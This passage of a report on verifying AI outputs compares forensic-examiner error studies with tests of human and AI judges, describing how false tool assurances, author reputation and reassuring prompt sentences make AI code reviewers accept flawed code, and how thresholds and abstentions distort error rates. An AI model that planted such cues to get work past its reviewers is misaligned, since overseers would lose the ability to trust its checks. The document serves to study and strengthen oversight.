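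A second experiment, in Dror and Charlton's *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), did compare verdicts made with and without a misleading story. Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with a story, for instance that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed 4 of 24 verdicts with a story and 2 of 24 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

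Larger studies have not found that context reliably leads experts into false identifications. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 examiners the same print with a report of either a murder or a forgery. Many who read about the murder felt it had affected them, but the two groups reached similar conclusions. Langenberg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) told examiners what another expert had supposedly concluded. The experts gave fewer definite conclusions and made fewer errors than a comparison group, while novices tended to follow wrong suggestions. Experts who know they are in a study may be more careful than they are at work. Still, these results suggest that the effect of context depends on the cue, the difficulty of the prints and the examiner's experience, and that the most famous result is not typical.

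### People who check an AI's answers

Someone who reads an AI's answer before checking it is in much the same position as the second fingerprint examiner, and two biases could lead them to accept a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and to neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

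*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without expertise could catch an AI's mistakes by doing research. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI, they gave a final estimate.

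Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not help: participants who had them gave the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, participants as a group did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

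After doing research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. The research therefore helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to make them doubt the wrong ones. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and took this as support for its answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

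Finding no contradiction justifies more confidence only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong. Research won't expose every wrong answer, but someone who weighs the findings correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. These participants became more confident, so they probably gave too much weight to findings that agreed with the AI. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias from seeing GPT-4's answer. That is plausible, but no group researched the questions without seeing the answer. GPT-4 was also wrong on only 12 questions, and online information may have been misleading for some of them.

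The guidance itself was mediocre. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants with the guidance gained as much confidence in wrong answers as the others did, but less in right ones. They also scored significantly worse in the first of two waves of recruits, 72% against 74%, but not in the second.

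An earlier experiment by the same team also found no benefit from human checking. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could chat with it before answering got 69%. People who also read AI-written arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from GPT-3.5 alone.

These results seem to conflict with a well-known study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts. On the general-knowledge questions, participants averaged 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The team suggests that people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

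That strategy can score higher than either partner alone without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 75% of any group of questions. If the person answers those 40 and defers to the model on the other 60, together they get 40 + 45 = 85 correct answers, but the person catches none of the model's 15 mistakes. The advantage disappears once the model also knows everything the person knows, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

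The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also did not appear in the study's other task, where participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. Few participants could have known those answers in advance, so the strategy would not have helped.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple procedures and questions with two possible answers. They did not test debates with several rounds, and they note that experts, or people given easier questions, might do better. Their experiment is good evidence that internet access and 20 minutes are not enough to make a non-expert an effective verifier.

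The form of the supporting evidence people see also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but their kinds of error did. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate follows from the published averages:

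false acceptance rate = (share accepted − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6.

| Supporting information | Answers accepted | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 60% | about 2% |

People who saw the explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who read the article. They also put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, and they worked faster, taking 25 seconds per answer instead of 46. But the explanations were one-sided, because Irons and colleagues had asked a model to justify each answer, while telling participants that a different AI would check it. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, but not often enough to protect the participants.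 The result shows the danger of one-sided explanations, and a model that argued for and against each answer might do less harm.

### AI judges and the information around the work

AI judges also receive information from other sources. A code reviewer, for example, may get the output of a static analyser, which looks for faults in code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when such a tool is wrong. They used pairs of functions from real software, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Judges from four vendors, in eleven configurations, saw a function and some notes about it, then decided whether the function was safe.

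Liu and Gao compared two kinds of false notes with true notes about the same operations, so that only the truth of the notes differed. False assurances stated that a missing safety check was present, and false alarms stated that an existing check was missing. With true notes, the model deepseek-chat falsely accepted 25% of the flawed functions by calling them safe. With false assurances, it falsely accepted 36%. In a second round with seven other models, false assurances significantly raised the false acceptance rate of four, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

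False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when given false alarms and 67% when given true notes. The model usually went to the relevant line and found the check when told it was missing, but more often moved on when told a check was present. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

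When asked to check each claim separately, deepseek-chat usually spotted false assurances, refuting 76% of them and 79% of false alarms. A function often contained several false claims, and the model more often refuted all of them when they were alarms, so showing that something is missing may still be harder than finding something that is there. Another model, kimi-k2.6, was hardly affected by either kind of claim, mainly because it called nearly every function unsafe.

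Information that isn't about the code can change the verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code but varied one sentence in the prompt. One pair of sentences attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. A second pair stressed either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed flaw. A third said that an automated analysis had marked the code as either safe or vulnerable. The table covers five of the models on C and C++ code. It shows how many percentage points higher each model's false acceptance rate was with the reassuring sentence than with the alarming one.

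| Judge | Author's reputation | Consequences stressed | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 35 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | 21 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 20 | 4 |

A negative number means that the judge accepted flawed code less often with the reassuring sentence than without it. GPT 5.2 did so for two of the three cues. Claude's −1 is a net figure. Attributing the code to the senior engineer instead of the junior developer made Claude accept 12 flawed programs that it would otherwise have rejected, but reject 15 that it would otherwise have accepted. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores the cue.

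The sentence about consequences had the most consistent effect. On average, mentioning the delays from false alarms raised the false acceptance rate by 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, whereas mentioning a security breach hardly changed it. Shahriar and colleagues treat this as a bias, but the verifier could partly be following the prompt, since someone who complains about false alarms may well want fewer of them. Either way, an instruction that sounds like harmless background can make the verifier accept much more flawed code than the prompt writer intended.

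None of the cues made the judges much better at telling flawed code from sound code. When a cue made a judge catch more flaws, it also made the judge reject more sound code, by almost the same number of points, so the cue in effect changed how readily the judge flagged code. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 caught a flaw only when the prompt named the senior engineer as the author. It described the real flaw in two cases, got it partly right in two, and gave a clearly wrong reason in the other five. The prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have made the reasoning look worse than it was.

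The author's reputation affected verdicts about twice as much when finding the flaw required following the program's logic as when the flaw had a recognisable pattern. Context seems to matter most when the verdict is uncertain, which is when people most want a second opinion.

### Three ways to control the order of information

Forensic scientists have developed procedures that control what an examiner knows and when. Dror and colleagues (2015) call one of them linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies and documents the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's reference sample, and records any later change to that first reading. Adapted to AI outputs, and combined with two other safeguards, the procedure might run as follows:

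1. Someone other than the verifier removes information that has no bearing on whether the output is correct.
2. The verifier studies the task and its source material, and writes down either an answer or what a correct answer must contain.
3. The verifier reads the generator's answer and records a verdict with reasons, without knowing anyone else's verdict.
4. The verifier receives any further information one piece at a time, and records each change of mind without deleting the earlier verdict.

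The Mayfield case supports examining the evidence before the reference, since Green's first reading was better than his revised one. It also shows that this order isn't enough on its own. Green had marked seven features before he saw Mayfield's print, but he told investigators that he ignored those marks when comparing prints. He never had to justify revising his first reading. The FBI has since changed its rules to require examiners to complete and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see any known print, according to the Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

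An AI's proposed answer is like the reference print, in that a verifier who reads it first may interpret the source material to fit. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants recorded an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, but they had done no research yet, so the estimate was little more than a guess. A better order would be to do the research, record an answer, and only then look at the AI's. This takes more time, and it helps little if the verifier can't make any progress on the problem alone.

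The second safeguard is to record a verdict before seeing someone else's. Liu and Gao cite research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. In their own test, however, an AI judge gave a verdict on the code alone, then read the notes and reconsidered. This made true notes slightly more useful, but raised accuracy under false assurances by only 5 points. The judge could abandon its first verdict, and only the final one counted. Keeping both verdicts would at least show which decisions depended on the notes, so someone could recheck them.

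In blind verification, a second person or model checks the first one's work without seeing the first verdict. The FBI introduced it for some cases after the Mayfield error, including those that rest on a single identification, according to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*. If a laboratory sent only identifications to a second examiner, the request itself would reveal the verdict, even with the first examiner's name and notes removed. To keep the check blind, the laboratory would also have to send some exclusions and inconclusive cases. Similarly, a second AI judge may not be blind if its prompt reveals that it receives only outputs the first judge accepted.

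The third safeguard is to withhold irrelevant information, which is more dependable than asking the verifier to ignore it. The five examiners in Dror's first experiment were told to disregard the Madrid story, but four changed their verdicts anyway. Liu and Gao told deepseek-chat to treat the tool's assurances as unverified claims. Its accuracy under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be chance. The first gain was probably inflated because the researchers had used the same functions to pick the best of several instructions. They also cite a study in which separating code from its unverifiable comments protected AI judges better than telling them to distrust the comments.

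### When the verifier needs context

Withholding too much information can make a verifier judge worse. A code reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to do, and a fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print came from, because surfaces distort prints in different ways. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the tool's notes, including true ones, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell by 10 percentage points on flawed functions that had true, relevant notes.

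The verifier should therefore still get information that helps it interpret the work, such as the surface, but it can usually do without information that only suggests a verdict, such as a suspect's confession. The same distinction may explain why people did better with three paragraphs from an article than with an AI's explanation. Like the explanation, the paragraphs saved time, but they left the conclusion to the reader. However, they were not sufficient for every answer, and people who saw them rejected more correct answers than people who had the whole article.

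An author's reputation is a harder case, because if junior developers make more mistakes, it seems reasonable to check their code more closely. Shahriar and colleagues reply that closer checking should not make a judge find more faults in sound code, yet the judges did find more. This shows that they were not simply being more careful. But a judge could also treat reputation as evidence, and accept a senior engineer's code more readily because such code is more often correct.

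An author's reputation is better left out of the verifier's verdict, because whoever uses the verdict may count it again. Suppose the author's record puts the odds that the code is correct at 4 to 1, and inspecting the code multiplies them by 5, giving 20 to 1, or about a 5% chance that the code is wrong. If the verifier has already included the record, and a manager who doesn't know this multiplies by 4 again, the odds become 80 to 1. The apparent chance of an error falls to about 1% without any new evidence.

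Something similar happened to Mayfield. The FBI investigated him only because of the fingerprint match, and what it learned about his life then made its examiners less willing to question the match.

Claims that are relevant but possibly wrong, such as a tool's statement that a safety check exists, can be checked separately before the verifier judges the code. In the version that worked best for Liu and Gao, the model first compared each claim with the code and quoted the line that settled it. In a second call, it judged the function using separate lists of confirmed and refuted claims. On 300 pairs of functions they had not used before, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, without reducing it when they were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% could be due to chance.

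Listing the refuted claims worked better in development than leaving them out, which suggests that showing the judge that the tool was wrong helps. The method doubles the number of model calls and works only for claims that the verifier can check against the work itself.

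## Scoring abstentions, thresholds and reasons

Even when a test uses items with known answers, some verdicts are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A verifier may abstain, hedge with "probably", or reject a wrong output for a reason unrelated to its fault. How testers score these verdicts can change the measured error rate severalfold.

### One handwriting test, several error rates

Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, had 86 document examiners compare questioned writing with samples from a known writer. The examiners chose among five verdicts:

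| Verdict: the known writer... | Different writers (3,713 decisions) | Same writer (2,863 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| wrote it | 3.1% | 54.0% |
| probably wrote it | 4.8% | 34.3% |
| no conclusion | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| probably did not write it | 47.8% | 2.1% |
| did not write it | 29.6% | 1.1% |

The researchers counted only definite verdicts as errors. Examiners made 114 false identifications in 3,713 decisions, so the false positive rate was 3.1%.

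Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that this error rate was too low. Leaving out the inconclusive verdicts reduces the denominator to 3,166 and raises the rate to 3.6%. Kukucka would also count "probably wrote it" as an error, because in his view jurors give it as much weight as a definite identification. That brought his figure to 8.2%, or 9.1% among examiners who had compared every set.

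In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that no single error rate can describe a five-level scale. They said they had already published the rate Kukucka wanted, and that its correct value was 9.3%. The table supports this figure, since 7.9% of decisions pointed to the wrong writer and 85.3% were not inconclusive, and dividing the first by the second gives 9.3%. They also denied that examiners could decline difficult sets, and said the juror studies he cited did not support his claim.

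The two sides mostly agree on the counts, except for the number of "probably" verdicts, but their rates measure different things. The 3.1% is the chance that a comparison of different writers ends in a definite false identification. The 9.3% is the chance that an examiner comparing different writers leans the wrong way, given that the examiner reaches any conclusion.

Kukucka is partly right that the study "effectively counted" inconclusives as correct. In the 3.1% error rate, an inconclusive verdict has the same effect as a correct exclusion, because it enlarges the denominator without adding an error. But the study also published the rates of correct verdicts, which inconclusives do not raise. Examiners correctly excluded the known writer in 29.6% of these decisions, or 77.4% including "probably did not write it", so a 3.1% error rate does not mean they were right 96.9% of the time.

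Whether "probably" should count as an acceptance depends on what happens next. The two sides disagree about the evidence on this for jurors. The question is easier to settle for an AI verifier, because someone can check whether the system releases an output that the verifier called "probably correct".

### Inconclusive verdicts in firearms studies

The scoring matters far more when inconclusive verdicts are common. In the firearms study by Monson and colleagues, examiners judged 2,842 pairs of non-matching bullets and reported 20 identifications, 961 eliminations and 1,861 inconclusives. The false positive rate is 0.7% if inconclusives stay in the denominator and 2.0% if they are left out. If every inconclusive counts as an error, the error rate is 66%.

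*A call for open science in forensics* (2024) objects that examiners called well over 40% of all comparisons in this study inconclusive. Each examiner decides when to call a comparison inconclusive, and that decision directly affects the measured error rate. In 2020 the researchers Dror and Scurich proposed treating an inconclusive as an error if a panel of experts or the other participants judged the evidence good enough for a conclusion.

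The opposing view is that some evidence is insufficient for a definite verdict. Neuman and colleagues compare an inconclusive verdict to a toxicology result below the detection limit, where the laboratory cannot say whether a drug is present. They still want laboratories to examine inconclusive verdicts, because one may indicate a fault in the analysis. Laboratory policy can also lead to inconclusive verdicts. In the firearms study, 7% of examiners worked under rules that did not let them eliminate a bullet based on its individual marks, so "inconclusive" may have been the closest verdict to an elimination that they could give.

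The 66% is therefore hard to defend as an error rate, but the 0.7% can make a verifier look better than it is. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that returns "inconclusive" every time, which makes it useless even though its error rate is zero. Similarly, three examiners in the handwriting study never gave a definite verdict, so they could not make an error under the study's definition.

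Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) want researchers to publish the whole table of verdicts, with one row for items that match and one for items that don't. This is their own proposal, not NIST policy. They consider an inconclusive verdict neither correct nor incorrect, because the examiner makes no claim about the source. It can still be appropriate or inappropriate, depending on whether the examiner followed the method's written criteria. An identification would be inappropriate if the examiner didn't follow the criteria, even if it was correct.

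This seems better than asking a panel, because agreement among experts is not ground truth. However, it requires written criteria, which many forensic methods lack. Criteria for an AI judge are easier to write. For example, the instructions might tell it to abstain whenever it cannot open a source that the answer cites.

The full table also shows that an inconclusive verdict can carry information, which a single error rate hides. Examiners called 65% of non-matching bullets inconclusive but only 20% of matching ones, so in this study an inconclusive verdict was evidence against a match.

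AI judges can also abstain if the reply format includes that option. In Shah and colleagues' test of outdated citations, the judge sometimes received a record that wrongly listed a replaced document as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 1 of 24 wrong answers in these cases and accepted the other 23. The researchers then added an option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence or that nobody could confirm the document's status. Gemini chose this option for 14 of the 24 answers and accepted the other 10. Its false acceptance rate falls from 96% to 42% if the system withholds those 14 answers, but rises to 100% if it releases them.

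Offering the option to abstain helped the other judges much less. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma 4 26B three times and Claude Opus 4.5 never. These judges seldom abstained even when their evidence conflicted, whereas forensic examiners may abstain too often.

### The decision threshold

A verifier can lower its false acceptance rate by accepting fewer outputs, without getting better at distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, separates this ability from the verifier's willingness to accept. It assumes that the verifier reduces each output to one number, the strength of the evidence that the output is correct, and accepts the output if that number exceeds a decision threshold.

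Suppose the strength of evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for wrong outputs and around 2 for correct ones. The two distributions overlap, so every threshold lets some errors through:

| Threshold | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.36 |

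Raising the threshold from 1 to 2.33 cuts the false acceptance rate from 16% to 1%, but it also raises the share of correct outputs rejected from 16% to 63%. The verifier is no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, which readers can't see from the false acceptance rate alone. If the verifier had improved, so that the evidence for correct outputs centred on 3 instead of 2, it could accept 1% of wrong outputs and still accept 75% of correct ones.

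The distance between the centres of the two distributions measures how well a verifier tells right from wrong. It is usually written *d′*, and a tester can estimate it from two rates:

*d′* = *z*(share of correct outputs accepted) − *z*(false acceptance rate),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. It equals 2 in every row of the table. The Youden index does not stay constant, so it can mistake a change of threshold for a change in ability.

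In the earlier experiment on feedback for students' programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much higher Youden index than a judge that accepted 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. Yet *d′* is about 1.1 for both, which suggests that Gemini was stricter but no better at telling invalid comments from valid ones.

Similarly, Llama-3.1-70B accepted far more wrong Python programs when a comment called them "correct code". Its *d′* was 0.95 without the comment and 1.17 with it, a difference that could be chance, so the comment seems to have lowered the judge's threshold for accepting programs rather than its ability to find bugs.

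These calculations assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Real distributions may not be, in which case two verifiers with the same *d′* at one threshold can have different values at another. Measuring both rates at several thresholds is safer.

If a verifier can also abstain, it has two thresholds, as *How to make better forensic decisions* (2022) explains. It accepts above the upper one, rejects below the lower one, and abstains in between. A five-level scale has four. The handwriting results can therefore show what happens as a court becomes less demanding:

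| Verdicts the court treats as an identification | Different writers | Same writer |
|---|---|---|
| Only "wrote it" | 3.1% | 54.0% |
| Also "probably wrote it" | 7.9% | 88.3% |
| Also "no conclusion" | 22.6% | 96.8% |

Seen this way, the dispute over "probably" verdicts is about which threshold to report. Counting them as identifications more than doubles the false positive rate but also raises the share of true matches identified from 54% to 88%. Reporting only one of these changes would be misleading.

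### What happens when the threshold moves

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted this model to the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study. He scaled perceived similarity so that prints from different fingers centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the best fit for prints from the same finger centred on 3.52 with a standard deviation of 1.54. Examiners declared an identification above 2.97 and an exclusion below 1.21.

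Thompson then measured how strongly an identification supports a same-finger match by dividing the share of same-finger pairs that examiners identify by the share of different-finger pairs that they identify. This likelihood ratio was about 500 at the examiners' own threshold, about 250 when the threshold was lowered to 2.75, and about 39 at 2.0. (His published parameters imply slightly lower values of about 430, 230 and 37, but the fall is just as steep.) The ratio drops so fast because true identifications are already common and can't increase much, while false ones start near zero and increase many times over.

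When an examiner reports only "identification", readers can't tell which threshold the examiner used. An examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed, for example, might use a lower one. Thompson therefore doubts that error rates from black-box studies apply to casework, where examiners may set their thresholds differently.

He also modelled a simple court that hears one eyewitness and one forensic examiner. It convicts if both identify the suspect, and half the time if the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the examiner's finding is inconclusive. Lowering the identification threshold from 3 to 2 and the exclusion threshold from 1.25 to 0.25 raised the share of guilty suspects convicted from 62.4% to 74.4% and the share of innocent suspects convicted from 1.6% to 6.3%.

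In Thompson's model, false identifications account for only about 0.6 points of the 4.7-percentage-point increase, although his abstract attributes this kind of danger to a lower threshold for identification. Nearly all the rest comes from the lower exclusion threshold, which turns correct exclusions into inconclusive verdicts, on which the court sometimes convicts. So how the user treats an inconclusive verdict can matter more than how often the examiner gives a wrong definite verdict.

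No threshold is best for every purpose. In Thompson's model, a false conviction counts as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The strictest thresholds he tried gave the best results when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the most lenient when 90% were. He stresses that the model illustrates a principle and does not estimate the error rates of real courts. The right threshold for an AI verifier also depends on factors outside the verifier, namely what share of outputs are wrong and how bad each kind of error is.

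### Rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason

A verifier that objects to a random 30% of outputs will catch 30% of the wrong ones without understanding any of them. Its false rejection rate would also be 30%, which would show that it is guessing. A more direct check is whether the objection identifies the actual fault.

Shah and colleagues also ran a case study on Indian rules for rooftop solar power. Each of 42 wrong answers relied on a clause that a later one had replaced, and the judges could see both clauses. When any objection counted as a catch, Qwen 2.5 14B caught 62% of the wrong answers and Gemma 4 26B caught 76%. When an objection counted only if the judge said that the clause was no longer in force, Qwen's rate fell to 33% and Gemma's to 24%. The judges nearly always named the right clause but often gave another reason for objecting to it. Qwen also objected to 40% of the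 matching answers that the key marked as correct, and Gemma to 45%.

Shah and colleagues do not rely on these figures, because the case study failed its own quality checks. The scoring software agreed with a human scorer on only 35 of 50 replies (70%), below the planned 95%. In all 15 disagreements the software had followed the written rule, so the researchers concluded that people find the rule hard to apply. The answer key also had problems, as human checkers accepted only 23 of 40 supposedly correct answers. Some of the "wrong" reasons may therefore have pointed to real faults that the key had missed, in which case the drop from 62% to 33% exaggerates how often the judge was right by luck.

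In the main test, which had a more reliable answer key, requiring the right reason made almost no difference to the stronger judges' scores. Given both documents, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 outdated citations and Gemini caught 43, with or without this requirement, while Claude's count fell from 38 to 37. The requirement mattered more when the judge had less information. In a pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for just 11.

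The scoring rule had a larger effect on correct answers. Claude objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current document, but it never claimed the document was out of date. Those objections are therefore weak evidence of how well it spots outdated documents. But if any objection blocks an answer, the user loses 19 correct answers regardless of the reasons.

In their 2026 conference paper on FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues argue more broadly for checking reasons. Most experiments on scalable oversight score only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge can reach the right verdict with a shortcut that works on today's problems but fails on harder ones. In a debate between two models, for instance, the verdict alone does not show whether the winner pointed out a real flaw or persuaded the judge with a bad argument.

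Their results suggest that finding an error and recognising that one exists are partly separate skills. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. The hardest task used 294 arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program but explained its errors incorrectly. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments, compared with a human baseline of 26%. However, a Claude model judged whether each explanation matched the expert's, and experts often disagreed with one another, so some valid explanations may have been counted as failures.

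A rejection for the wrong reason should still count as a rejection when calculating the false acceptance rate, because the verifier did stop the wrong output. But it is weaker evidence that the verifier will stop the next one. If the generator can revise its work, it may also fix the fault the verifier named and leave the real one, and the revised output may then pass. Testers should therefore report separately how many rejections named the real fault.

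### What a test report should contain

Suppose an AI judge states how likely each output is to be correct, and a tester gives it 200 wrong outputs and 200 correct ones:

| Judge's stated probability | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 6 | 90 |
| 80% to 94% | 14 | 60 |
| 50% to 79% | 30 | 26 |
| Under 50% | 140 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

A reader can work out the rates at three thresholds from this table. Accepting outputs rated 95% or more gives a false acceptance rate of 3% (6 of 200) and accepts 45% of correct outputs. At 80% the figures are 10% and 75%, and at 50% they are 25% and 88%. The judge's probabilities do not need to be accurate for this, as long as correct outputs tend to get higher ones. If a judge gives only a yes or no, the tester can run it several times on each output and vary the number of acceptances required to pass.

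Each rate should be reported with its denominator and how abstentions are handled. At the 80% threshold, the false acceptance rate is 20 of 200 (10%) if the system holds back the outputs on which the judge abstained, and 30 of 200 (15%) if it releases them. Excluding abstentions gives 20 of 190 (10.5%), which describes the judge's verdicts but not what reaches the user.

The report should also state which threshold the working system uses and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results. Someone who tries many thresholds and publishes the one with the best results will probably understate the error rate on new outputs. The report should also give the number of rejected wrong outputs for which the judge named the real fault. If that were 120 of the 170 rejected at the 80% threshold, the judge would have rejected 85% of the wrong outputs but named the real fault in only 60%.

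## Turning test results into a bound with sample sizes and base rates

An AI judge that accepts 6 of 200 wrong outputs in a test has a measured false acceptance rate of 3%. With another 200 wrong outputs from the same generator, it might have accepted 2 or 11, so anyone who relies on the judge needs an upper limit that the true rate probably doesn't exceed.

### From a count of errors to an upper limit

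The usual choice is the 95% upper confidence limit, the highest true error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. For 6 errors in 200, the limit is about 6%, twice the measured rate.

The calculation is simplest when the judge made no errors. If its true false acceptance rate is *f*, it rejects all *n* wrong outputs with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives

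upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a judge accepts none of 300 wrong outputs, the upper limit on its rate of accepting wrong outputs is about 1%, because a judge with a true rate of 1% would still pass such a test about one time in 20. In the experiment on scientific data analyses, GPT-5.2 accepted none of 21 faulty output files, which gives an upper limit of 13%. Only wrong outputs count towards the sample size *n*.

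Each error the judge makes raises the number of wrong outputs needed to support the same limit:

| Upper limit to show | No errors | 1 error | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 7,800 |

If 5% of a generator's outputs are wrong, experts would have to check about 60,000 outputs to find 3,000 natural errors. Few testers can check that many, so there is reason to doubt a claim that a judge accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 natural errors.

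The limit also assumes that the tester ran one test and reported it. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true false acceptance rate of 1%, on separate sets of 300 wrong outputs. The chance that at least one prompt accepts none of its 300 is about 63%. The developer should choose the prompt first and then test it on new outputs.

PCAST's error rates for fingerprint examiners, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, were upper limits of this kind. The measured rates were lower. Examiners made 6 false identifications in 3,628 conclusive comparisons (1 in 604) in the FBI's 2011 study, and 42 in 995 (1 in 24) in a Miami-Dade police study. PCAST wanted jurors to hear the upper limits because it thought the main danger was understating the false positive rate.

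In the Miami-Dade study, 35 of the 42 errors looked like clerical slips. Without them, the upper limit would have been 1 in 73. PCAST counted them anyway, on the principle that researchers should not exclude errors after seeing the results. The same principle makes sense for AI verifiers, since a wrong output that passes because software misread the verdict still reaches the user.

PCAST lists four accepted formulas for the limit, which give values between 1.9% and 3.2% when there are no errors in 100 comparisons. The choice of formula matters much less than the choice of test items, but a report should name the formula it uses.

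Hendricks and Neumann object to telling jurors that a rate "could be as high as" the upper confidence limit, because this doesn't tell them how probable such a rate is. They are right that a 95% limit doesn't give that probability. It comes from a method that gives a limit at or above the true rate in at least 95% of studies, if its assumptions hold. The Bayesian analysis they propose does give a probability, but it requires assuming which rates were plausible before the test. An upper limit is still useful for deciding whether to rely on a verifier, as long as nobody mistakes it for the best estimate.

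### Why some test items count for less

These formulas assume that verdicts are independent. If a test has ten wrong answers to each of 30 questions, a judge that misunderstands one question may accept all ten answers to it. The 300 wrong answers therefore provide much less information than 300 wrong answers to different questions would.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if verdicts within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* items in each group,

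effective number of items = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, 2,400 verdicts on 300 prompts give about as much information as 510 independent verdicts. If the checker made no errors, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.6%, compared with 0.12% if all 2,400 verdicts were independent. A tester who doesn't know the correlation can count each prompt once, which gives a cautious limit of 1%.

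The same problem arises when wrong outputs share an author, a topic, or a method of planting errors. Which grouping matters depends on what the limit should cover. A limit for contract law can come from many contract questions, but a limit for law in general needs questions from many areas, and 1,000 questions from only three are a poor basis for it.

Asking the same judge about each item several times adds very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of Qwen3 judges in repeated verdicts on the same items, so five verdicts on one item give barely more information than one.

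Forensic studies usually reuse both examiners and test items. The FBI's study had 169 examiners, but only 224 different pairs of non-matching prints. Hendricks and Neumann criticise PCAST for treating the comparisons as independent. They reanalysed the FBI study by simulating it many times with different error rates and keeping the rates that produced results like the real ones. Their estimates generally agreed with the published rates but had much wider intervals. The upper limit of 1 in 306 is therefore probably too low.

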